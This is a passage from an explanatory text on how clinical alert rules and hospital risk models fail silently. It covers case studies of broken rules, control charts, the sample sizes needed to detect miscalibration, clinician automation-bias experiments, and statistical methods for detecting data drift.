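In both the amiodarone and the antiplatelet case, the software stopped recognising a drug. The thyroid rule triggered an alert only if it found amiodarone, so it produced too few alerts, whereas the antiplatelet rule triggered one if it found no antiplatelet drug, so it produced too many. A changed code can therefore cause missed or false alerts, depending on whether the rule checks for the code's presence or absence. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory that changed the code for its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", after which alerts began to appear for patients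 who had just had the test.

### Why the thyroid alerts declined so slowly

The lead reminders stopped completely, but the thyroid alerts declined gradually. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the rule still worked for them. Patients who started the drug after November 2009 had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The fault therefore didn't affect the number of alerts until late 2010. After that, the number fell only as fast as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

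A rough calculation shows how gradual this was. If the total number of patients on amiodarone stays constant and 40% of them stop taking it each year, no alerts are missing in the first year after the code change, 40% are missing by the end of the second year, and 64% by the end of the third. The 40% stopping rate was chosen to roughly match the researchers' estimate that the hospital lost 29% of its thyroid alerts over the whole 39 months, and it gives a loss of about 28%.

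However, the count falls by only about 1% a week. The hospital should have had roughly 28 of these alerts a day, or nearly 200 a week, so the weekly fall is about two alerts. The normal difference between a weekday and a Sunday is much larger.

An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing either, because the alert still appeared for some patients on amiodarone. When it did not appear, the obvious explanation was that the patient's thyroid test was up to date.

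### Looking for faults elsewhere

Wright and colleagues also emailed a survey to members of a professional association for chief medical information officers, who oversee the clinical software at their hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction of this kind, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from testing, and six from reports on alert performance. Nobody was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

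The survey is weak evidence of how common such faults are. The sample was small and was not designed to be representative. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to reply, but they could not report malfunctions they had never discovered, so the survey could overestimate or underestimate the frequency.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched for faults directly at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital that uses Epic's software. Their data covered 226 rules over five years, for a total of 8,300 alert-months (a rule that is active for one month contributes one alert-month). Kassakian examined a graph of each rule's firing rate and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. The team then went through edit records and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff.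 Eight of the 21 had an innocent explanation, four were malfunctions, and nine remained unexplained. Neither the analysts nor the users had previously identified any of the four malfunctions:

- An alert made sure that doctors ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, through a special set of orders. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance in 2015 put the real drug in the list instead, and alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10.
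- Staff had to switch on a flu vaccination alert by hand every year. In two of the winters, the analyst who normally did this was on leave, and the alert stayed off.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which some chemotherapy doses depend on, applied to one cancer clinic. In 2014 the clinic's department ceased to exist in the software, which uses departments mainly for billing and scheduling. The alerts dropped to zero.
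- An analyst edited an alert about drugs for coronary artery disease. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled, from about 200 a month. Nobody could explain why.

At this rate, a hospital with 200 rules would have about 1.2 new malfunctions a year. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four a year. Both figures exclude faults that did not show up on a graph.

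Much less is known about harm to patients. Researchers who searched three databases in April 2022 found 28 articles describing 130 malfunctions of rules, but only 29 of the descriptions included the potential impact on care. When a reminder fails to appear, the patient may still get the test, since many doctors would have ordered it anyway.

### Control charts on firing rates

An expert had to go through the graphs in Oregon, so Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether a simple statistical method could do the job. They used a control chart, which separates ordinary variation in a count from changes that need an explanation. Their version, a c-chart, plots the number of alerts in each week or month around the long-run average. If alerts occur independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count, a measure of its usual variation, is the square root of its average. An alert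 that appears 81 times a month on average has a standard deviation of 9, so nearly every month should have between 54 and 108 alerts, within three standard deviations of the average.

The method flagged a rule if its counts met any of four conditions: a single count more than three standard deviations from the average; two out of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side; eight counts in a row on the same side of the average; or six or more in a row that steadily rose or fell. These conditions can detect slow changes as well as sudden ones.

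The method works only if the number of patients who could trigger the alert stays fairly constant and there is a stable period to use as a baseline. Only 154 of the 226 rules were suitable. These included 19 of the 21 that Kassakian had picked out by eye, and the charts flagged 18 of those 19, a sensitivity of 95%. The charts also flagged 44 rules that he had considered normal, so the positive predictive value was 29% (18 of 62).

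The study treated one person's 21 choices as the correct answer, so both figures measure agreement with him, and he had looked at the same data. A second reviewer agreed with him on all ten graphs they compared, but most of the 21 were not confirmed malfunctions. The study reports control-chart signals for three of the four confirmed malfunctions, and those three make up about 5% of the 62 flagged rules. The share could be about 20% if every unexplained case was a malfunction. Nobody investigated the other 44 flagged rules, so some of them could also have had faults.

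In theory, a control chart could have exposed the amiodarone fault about two years before the demonstration, though still more than a year after the code change. At about 850 alerts a month, the standard deviation is 29, so the lower limit is about 10% below the average. In the rough calculation above, the count falls by about 4% a month once the decline begins, so it would cross the limit in the third month.

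Real alert counts are less regular, partly because one patient can trigger a burst of alerts. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six statistical methods, all more elaborate, on known malfunctions. Five found the sudden stop in the lead reminders, and the sixth found the slow decline in the thyroid alerts. A hospital that relied on only one of these methods could easily have missed one of the faults.

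Graphs of firing rates also help little with a rule that has never worked correctly, because there is no normal period to compare with. Wright and colleagues collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites for their 2018 article, and 37 of them had been present since the rule went into use. For example, an analyst might enter 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia screening alert. In 14 of the 68 cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, which may not change how often the alert fires.

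Hospitals can look for faults in a new rule by first running it with its alerts hidden from staff. Partners HealthCare, the group that includes the Brigham, did this for at least two weeks with each of 248 new or revised alerts and reminders, and its staff checked a sample of patient records by hand. They found a malfunction or significant room for improvement in 92 of the alerts and reminders (37%). All 92 had already passed a round of testing.

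### Missing alerts and extra alerts

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, while reviews of firing rates found 17 and testing found five. In 33 cases the rule produced alerts for the wrong patients, and in 18 it failed to produce alerts that it should have. Wrong alerts may not be the more common fault, because if most faults are found through complaints, a collection of known faults will contain more of the kind that people complain about. The article cites the earlier Boston study for its claim that users are much more likely to report wrong alerts than missing ones, so the claim is not an independent finding from the 68 cases.

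Individual cases provide better evidence. One hospital used an outside service to judge whether orders for scans were appropriate. A connection fault cut off the service's results for four days, and an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day disappeared. The hospital received no complaints and learned of the fault from an automated check on how often the alert appeared.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software ignored or mishandled how a patient takes a drug. In one case, a rule triggered alerts calling for blood tests in patients who used cyclosporine eye drops. The tests are needed to monitor the dose of cyclosporine capsules, which help prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, but are not needed for the drops. Doctors dismissed the alerts and typed comments such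 as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", which led staff to the fault. User comments exposed two other faults that produced unnecessary alerts.

One of the researchers discovered one of the missing-alert cases after he saw a Facebook advertisement for a nasal spray and thought to check his organisation's drug lists. The rule reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, which is taken as a pill. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added the spray to the list. Smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the reminder.

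Unnecessary alerts are easier to notice than missing ones because they interrupt someone, who can check them against the patient and see that they are wrong. When an alert is missing, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who doesn't need one. To notice the fault, a doctor would have to remember the rule and recognize that the patient meets its conditions, and a doctor who can do that has little need of the alert.

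Extra alerts can also go unnoticed, as the doubled heart-disease alert in Oregon shows. An increase of 200 alerts a month is about seven a day across a whole hospital, and none of them would have looked as absurd as a mammogram for a baby boy. Clinicians also dismiss most alerts, so one more wrong alert may not seem worth reporting. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. Staff overrode eight of the most common ones 95% of the time on average, and most of the others about 75% of the time.

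Even when users notice a fault, the people who could fix it may not hear about it. In Boston, Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions that software developers and patient-safety leaders were mostly unaware of. The scoping review *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* describes how hospitals rely mainly on clinicians' reports to find problems with health software generally, and how these reports often arrive well after the problem began.

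A flood of alerts can last for days even at a well-run organisation. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction to Improve Mature Organizational Clinical Decision Support Processes* describes a recent malfunction that disrupted clinical work with excessive alerts at an organisation with advanced analytics and an established system for overseeing its rules. Ten days is still short compared with the 850 days for the lead reminders.

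### Rules that work as written but are out of date

In the amiodarone case, the program looked for drug code 40, as it was written to do. But the hospital had wanted a rule that covered everyone who takes amiodarone, and after November 2009 the program no longer covered all of them. It had departed from the rule's specification, the description in medical terms of what the rule should do. The test patients in the 2013 demonstration exposed the fault.

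A test patient won't reveal a problem if the rule's specification is out of date. Suppose new guidelines advise a thyroid test every six months for patients on amiodarone, but the hospital's rule still waits a year. The rule passes every test based on its specification. The alerts appear at the usual time and in the usual numbers, so users wouldn't notice anything wrong and a control chart wouldn't show a change. Patients whose doctors rely on the alert are tested six months late.

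Published counts of malfunctions are little help in estimating how often rules follow outdated advice. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to work as designed or expected, and a rule that follows outdated advice is working as designed. None of the ten causes in their classification is a change in medical guidelines. The closest is an error in the original design, such as leaving out a type of drug that the rule should have covered.

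One alert at the Mayo Clinic comes close to this kind of failure, though the change was in hospital policy rather than in a guideline. The alert warned staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. In April 2023 staff began overriding it much more often, and it soon made up almost 10% of all overridden alerts. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the rule's logic or recent change to it. The rise had begun around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask against COVID-19.

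The new masking policy was probably not the only cause. Most of the overrides came from one site with high staff turnover and unusually complex patients, where many nurses thought checking isolation precautions was not their job. The hospital had designed the alert for infection-control staff and later extended it to nurses and doctors. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

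This problem came to light because overrides surged after the policy change. In the thyroid example, the numbers would stay the same, so somebody would have to compare the rule with current guidelines to find the problem. The comparison is easy because the one-year interval is written in the rule, but a hospital with hundreds of rules has to repeat it for each one whenever the advice changes.

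## Why is a wrong probability harder to recognise than a broken rule?

Anyone can compare a rule's one-year interval with current medical advice. But no guideline gives the correct risk of sepsis for a patient with a lactate of 2 mmol/L and a blood culture order, so a doctor has nothing to check the invented model's estimate of 16.8% against.

Risk models are arguably harder to check than rules. A rule has a correct output for every patient, so one test can prove that it is broken. A risk model has no such standard for a single patient, and one outcome can't refute a probability. The model's error may also be small and spread over many patients, and it can arise without any change to the model's code or settings. Some of these difficulties also apply to rules.

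### What one test patient can prove

Suppose a rule should trigger an alert at a lactate of 4 mmol/L or more. A tester can create a fictitious patient with a lactate of 5 in a copy of the record system, and if no alert appears, the rule is broken. The test takes minutes, and the tester doesn't need to know what happens to real patients. Challen and colleagues similarly describe rules as predictable, but say that people can judge an opaque model's predictions only by the final outcome, so a fault may be discovered only after long use.

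A failed test shows that a rule is broken, but a broken rule can pass some tests. The broken amiodarone alert would still have worked for a test patient with the old drug code, so a tester who happened to choose such a patient would have found nothing wrong.

A test patient can also expose faults in a model's software or data, such as the unit error that turned a risk of 5.7% into 99.9%. If the screen shows the expected 5.7%, the tester knows that the data arrived intact and the program calculated correctly, but still can't tell whether 5.7% is the right risk for patients like this one.

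A risk describes a group of similar patients, so no patient has one right risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a lactate of 2, the risk was 8% overall but 16.8% among the 200 patients who worried a doctor. Each of those 200 belongs to both groups, so 8% is correct if the record contains only the lactate, and 16.8% is correct if it also contains the doctor's worry. The hospital can check either figure only by counting outcomes in a group.

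### What one outcome can prove

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 7% risk of sepsis, but their true rate has risen to 8.75%. For any one patient, developing sepsis is 1.25 times as likely at 8.75% as at 7%, and staying well is 0.98 times as likely, so either outcome is very weak evidence about which rate is true.

Predictions close to 0% or 100% are much easier to refute. If a predicted risk of 99.9% were correct, only one in 1,000 patients with that prediction would stay well. Two or three who stayed well would be enough to expose the unit fault.

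For less extreme predictions, a standard formula gives the number of patients a hospital needs to detect an error:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ is the true one. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the predictions are correct, counting errors in both directions. The factor 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error. For a rise from 7% to 8.75%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.737. Its square, 0.544, divided by 0.0175² gives about 1,780 patients.

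A hospital with 200 such patients a month would need nine months. It would also have to wait for the label lag, the time between a prediction and its outcome label, which adds another month if the model predicts death within 30 days.

It takes so long because chance can easily hide the extra cases. Each month, the model predicts 14 cases among 200 patients, but 17 or 18 occur on average. Even if the model were perfect, the monthly count would vary with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a month with 18 cases would look normal. After nine months, the model has predicted about 125 cases and the hospital has seen about 156. The standard deviation for the nine-month total is only about 11, so chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

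The size of the error makes a very large difference.

| True rate (predicted: 7%) | Extra cases per 1,000 patients | Patients needed | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 7 | about 10,700 | 4.5 years |
| 8.75% | 17.5 | about 1,780 | 9 months |
| 10.5% | 35 | about 470 | 10 weeks |
| 14% | 70 | about 130 | 3 weeks |

These figures are based on the assumptions that every patient has the same predicted risk, that outcomes are independent and that the hospital tests only once, at the end. Testing every month by the same standard would produce more false alarms.

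Large errors are quick to detect if someone looks for them. When the invented hospital made cultures routine, patients with a predicted risk of 16.8% had a true risk of 8%, and the hospital would need about 120 outcomes to detect the difference. In 2011, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 7.6% when the true rate was 2.8%, and a surgical unit would have needed only about 190 operations to detect the error.

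### Small errors and unchanged code

In the nine-month example, the hospital sees 3.5 more cases a month than the model predicts. If 20 doctors share the patients, each sees one extra case about every six months, which no doctor could notice from experience.

A rule's errors can be just as thinly spread, as with the Boston hospital's thyroid alerts. But each missing alert was a definite mistake that anyone could have confirmed from the patient's chart, whereas a prediction of 7% for one patient isn't definitely wrong even though the true rate for the group is 8.75%.

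A small average error can also conceal a large one in a few patients. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients each month are on a ward where the true rate has risen to 24.5%, while everywhere else it is still 7%. The overall rate is again 8.75%. Someone who checked that ward alone could detect the change after roughly 25 patients, in less than six weeks instead of nine months, but they would have to think of checking it. A hospital that checks 20 wards separately should expect about one false alarm even if the model is right everywhere.

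A model can fail without any change to its code, but this is the weakest reason to think that a wrong probability is harder to recognise than a broken rule, because rules can fail that way too. A hospital can confirm that its model, inputs and alert threshold are exactly the ones it approved, and the predictions can still be wrong. The amiodarone rule also failed without being edited, because a drug code changed.

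The cause may be easier to find in some cases than in others. An investigator can look up a new drug code in a computer system, but a gradual change in how readily doctors order blood cultures leaves no such record.

### Can clinicians tell when a prediction is wrong?

Doctors can see and hear things that aren't in the record, so they might recognise a wrong prediction without waiting for outcomes. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable people are for the result.

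In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her team at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The participants read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Models that the team had deliberately trained to be biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

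One of the biased models gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model was using. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them, and the difference could be due to chance.

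A model that has worked well for years may be especially persuasive when it is wrong. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, approximated this situation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

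Two recent experiments came closer to a risk model by using percentages. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an estimated risk of cancer. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Trainees in their last two years did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

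In the other experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. In their final answers, the experts also gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate, so a wrong figure could pull an answer towards it even when the expert didn't adopt it.

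Clinicians do catch many dangerous errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 physicians in a simulated ward AI recommendations for drug and fluid doses to treat sepsis. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

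Some physicians even make good use of poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases in which an AI system's advice was often poor. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the advice prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

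Both sepsis experiments concerned treatment, and an intensive-care physician knows roughly what dose a patient should get. Nobody has a comparable sense of whether a patient's risk is 7% or 8.75%. In the breast-imaging experiment, even the smallest error was 33 points, about 19 times that difference. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether clinicians would notice moderate decay, but they probably couldn't.

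Small errors also do less harm to any one patient. A change from 7% to 8.75% would rarely alter a doctor's decision unless an alert threshold lay between the two values. The harm falls mainly on patients near the threshold, and there can be many of them over several years.

### Warnings and withheld predictions

If clinicians can't recognise wrong predictions unaided, the software could withhold the doubtful ones, as Challen and colleagues recommend. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. In some cases, the software replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for the conditions where the model's predictions were potentially harmful, almost all of them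 wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (share of those not needed) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (share of those needed) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but didn't reduce missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken the message that a prediction had been withheld to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed that they understood it. Withholding would probably work less well in a hospital, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to rely on a detector instead, and the detectors tested on intensive-care data missed many unfamiliar patients.

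Training clinicians about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received only error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received deliberate errors in half of their cases.

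More specific warnings can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. In the first phase, people told that the system was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the patterns that revealed its mistakes, compared with 29% for people told nothing about its accuracy. People given the same information in the form "80% correct" made errors on 20%.

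Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed physicians ChatGPT's benchmark score and, next to each of its recommendations, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating. The ratings came from three other language models. These cues raised the physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. All of these warnings require a person or another system to know roughly how often or where the advice is wrong. After a silent failure, a hospital may still be giving staff the accuracy figure from before the model decayed.

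### How far the comparison holds

Being easy to test helps a rule only if somebody runs the test. The lead reminders in Boston were missing for 850 days, although a test with one fictitious two-year-old patient would have exposed the fault on any of them. Staff can also notice the extra work when either a rule or a model produces too many alerts, as Michigan's nurses did in the spring of 2020.

Rules also rely on facts about patients that no test patient can confirm. A lactate cut-off of 4 mmol/L is useful only if patients above it are much more likely to have sepsis than those below it. If many patients start taking a drug that raises lactate, as linezolid can, the rule will pass every test while more and more of its alerts are wrong. The hospital would have to count outcomes to measure the decline, just as it would for a model.

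In this situation, the rule may even be harder to check than the model, because it doesn't come with an expected number of correct alerts. If a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 7%, the hospital can compare the number of cases among them with the 70 the model predicts.

Rules are easier to correct than models when medical advice changes. An analyst can change a rule's testing interval on the day a new guideline appears. Challen and colleagues point out that a model is harder to update after a sudden change, such as the withdrawal of a drug, because there are no data yet from patients treated in the new way.

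A model with only a few inputs is easier to check than one like Epic's because people can read it. A doctor who reads the invented sepsis formula can see how much weight it gives a culture order and can predict, without outcome data, that routine cultures will make the predicted risks too high. But the hospital can learn what the true risks are now only by counting cases.

To compare rules and models directly, researchers would have to measure how long hospitals take to detect similar faults in each, but the studies described so far don't provide this. Wright and colleagues measured how long faults in rules lasted, but most of the studies of model decay applied models to old records, so no users could have noticed a problem.

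When a model's software and data are in order but the risk for given inputs has changed moderately, a hospital needs outcomes from hundreds or thousands of patients to show that the predictions are wrong. One well-chosen test patient is enough to show that a rule has departed from its specification. The available evidence supports this difference in what proof requires, but not the broader claim that a model's failure is always harder to detect than a rule's.

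## Can changes in the input data reveal the failure before outcomes are known?

Label lag delays any check against outcomes, but a hospital has its patients' data immediately. Monitoring software can therefore compare recent inputs with older ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the general scheme, in which the software measures how much a current sample differs from a reference sample and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.

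These tests compare groups of patients, so they can detect a change even if no individual patient is unusual, such as when the share of patients over 80 doubles.

### One variable at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the values of one variable in two samples. At every possible cut-off, it compares the share of patients below that value in each sample, and its result is the largest difference. For example, if 70% of last year's patients had a lactate below 2 mmol/L, 60% of this month's do, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the result is 0.10.

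Whether chance could explain that gap depends on the number of patients. With n patients in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate, a gap triggers an alarm if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.136 for 200 patients and 0.086 for 500, so the gap of 0.10 triggers an alarm only with 500. With 20,000 patients in each sample, a gap of 0.014 is enough, even if it makes no difference to anyone's care.

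The population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit scores, measures the size of a change instead. It divides the values into bins and adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Reference | Current | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
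| 2 to below 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 or more | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |

The total is about 0.047. By a common convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so lactate would count as stable. But the share of patients with a lactate of 4 or more has risen by half, and so have the alerts from a rule with that threshold. The convention's cutoffs do not depend on how a model or rule uses the variable.

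The index also varies by chance in small samples. With ten bins and 100 patients in each sample, it averages roughly 0.18 even if nothing has changed.

Either method would quickly detect the change in ordering caused by the invented hospital's new policy on blood cultures. If the share of patients with a culture order rises from 20% to 95%, the index is 3.2.

A real model may have hundreds of inputs. If a hospital tests 200 unchanged variables at the 5% level, it should expect ten false alarms in each round of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round to at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive, so the hospital would need about 900 patients in each sample, instead of 370, to detect the gap of 0.10 in lactate. Even with the correction, a hospital that repeats the round every week would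 get two or three false alarms a year.

Testing variables separately also misses changes in the relationships between them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a high lactate and half have a culture order, both last year and this year. If the patients with a high lactate were the same ones who had a culture order last year, but the two are unrelated this year, each variable's distribution is still unchanged.

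### Whole samples and model scores

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. A formula scores the similarity of any two patients, from 1 for identical records down to nearly 0 for very different ones. The software averages this score over pairs of old patients, pairs of new patients, and mixed pairs with one of each. The result is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If the two groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

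To find out how large a result chance could produce, the software divides the patients at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 999 times with a new division each time. If fewer than 5% of these results are as large as the real one, the software raises an alarm.

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell earlier patients from recent ones. The hospital trains it on half of the patients and tests it on the other half. If the earlier and recent groups are the same size and nothing has changed between them, the classifier should be right for about 100 of 200 test patients. More than about 114 correct answers would be unlikely to be luck. The classifier also shows which patients look most typical of the recent period, which can help staff find the cause of the change.

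The hospital can also compare the risk model's scores from the two periods instead of the inputs. This test mainly detects changes that affect the predictions. Comparing alert counts, like the one that rose at the German community hospital, is a crude version of this method.

Much of the later research follows a comparison of detection methods by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing many images of one class. The table gives the share of these changes that some of the methods detected at the 5% significance level.

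| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores, tested one by one | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw inputs, tested one by one | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw inputs, MMD | 28% | 55% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's scores worked best, and every hospital with a model already has these scores. But this method detected only 14% of small changes with 100 images and 54% with 10,000. It detected the removal of images of one class, which resembles a prevalence shift, in 7% of tests with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Patient records are very different from these images, so the percentages don't indicate how well the method would perform in a hospital.

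Some of the detected changes were harmless. In one test, the new photographs showed familiar objects from other angles. The method detected this change easily, but the model recognised the objects as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the true labels of the few images that the domain classifier ranks as most typical of the new data, and checking the model's accuracy on them. A hospital could do this for a diagnosis that a doctor can confirm from the chart, but not for an event that has yet to happen.

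### Identical inputs, different risks

Two hypothetical hospitals use the invented sepsis model. Each has 1,000 patients with a lactate of 2 mmol/L and no culture order, and the model gives them all a risk of 5.7%. At the first hospital, 57 of them develop sepsis. At the second, where a more dangerous infection is spreading, 114 do. Because the inputs and scores are identical, any test that uses only them must give the same result for both hospitals. Such a test would also miss this change within a single hospital if the inputs stayed the same.

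A new infection might also change patients' temperatures or laboratory results, and a test of the input data could detect that. But this would be a side effect of the change in risk, and the hospital can't count on it.

An alarm can also go off when the predictions have barely changed. Suppose the model has another input, arrival by ambulance, which adds 0.01 to the logit. If the share of patients who arrive by ambulance rises from 10% to 60%, the stability index for this variable is 1.3, far above the usual limit. But arriving by ambulance raises a predicted risk of 16.8% only to 16.9%. The new ambulance patients might still be sicker in ways the model doesn't measure, so the hospital can't dismiss the alarm without investigating.

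### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

With the right assumptions, a hospital can also estimate how accurate its model is on new patients whose outcomes it doesn't know. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary model, this requires assumptions that allow only one possible value for the risk, p(y|x), at each combination of inputs. If they allow more than one, different levels of accuracy are possible even when the hospital knows the old data and the new inputs perfectly.

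An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a model's only input is a blood test that is positive in 80% of patients who develop sepsis and 20% of those who don't. At first, 10% of patients develop sepsis, so 26% test positive. Later, 32% test positive. If this is a covariate shift, the risk for a given test result is the same as before. If it is a prevalence shift, the prevalence of sepsis must have risen to 20%, because 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.

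| | Before | After a covariate shift | After a prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive test | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| Risk if positive | 30.8% | 30.8% | 50% |
| Risk if negative | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 10% | 11.7% | 20% |
| Patients whom the test classifies wrongly | 20% | 24% | 20% |

The unchanged model predicts 11.7 cases per 100 patients. That is correct after a covariate shift, but after a prevalence shift it is a little over half the true number. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the hospital needs other information, such as news of an outbreak, to decide which shift occurred.

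Once the hospital has chosen which shift to assume, it can estimate the model's error rate on new patients fairly simply, by calculating a weighted error rate on old patients whose outcomes are known. For a covariate shift, it uses importance weighting to make the old patients resemble the new ones. For a prevalence shift, it estimates the new prevalence, as in the example, and reweights the old patients with and without the outcome to match. Neither method works if the risk for given inputs has changed in some other way, as it did when cultures became routine.

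Garg and colleagues also propose a method for estimating a model's error rate from its confidence. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of old patients, and its confidence is below 70% for 10% of them. The method then uses 70% as the cut-off, so if confidence is below 70% for 18% of new patients, the estimated error rate is 18%. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

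The method assumes that the number of predictions below the same confidence cut-off still matches the number of errors. But the failed lactate feed made the invented model more confident about a high-risk patient. Among such patients, the method's accuracy estimate would rise just as the model began to miss them. The method also estimates overall accuracy, which is of little use when the outcome is rare.

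*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect of a wrong assumption with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity fell in two tests, in one because customers really became less active and in the other because a simulated fault replaced half of the activity records with zeros. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught.

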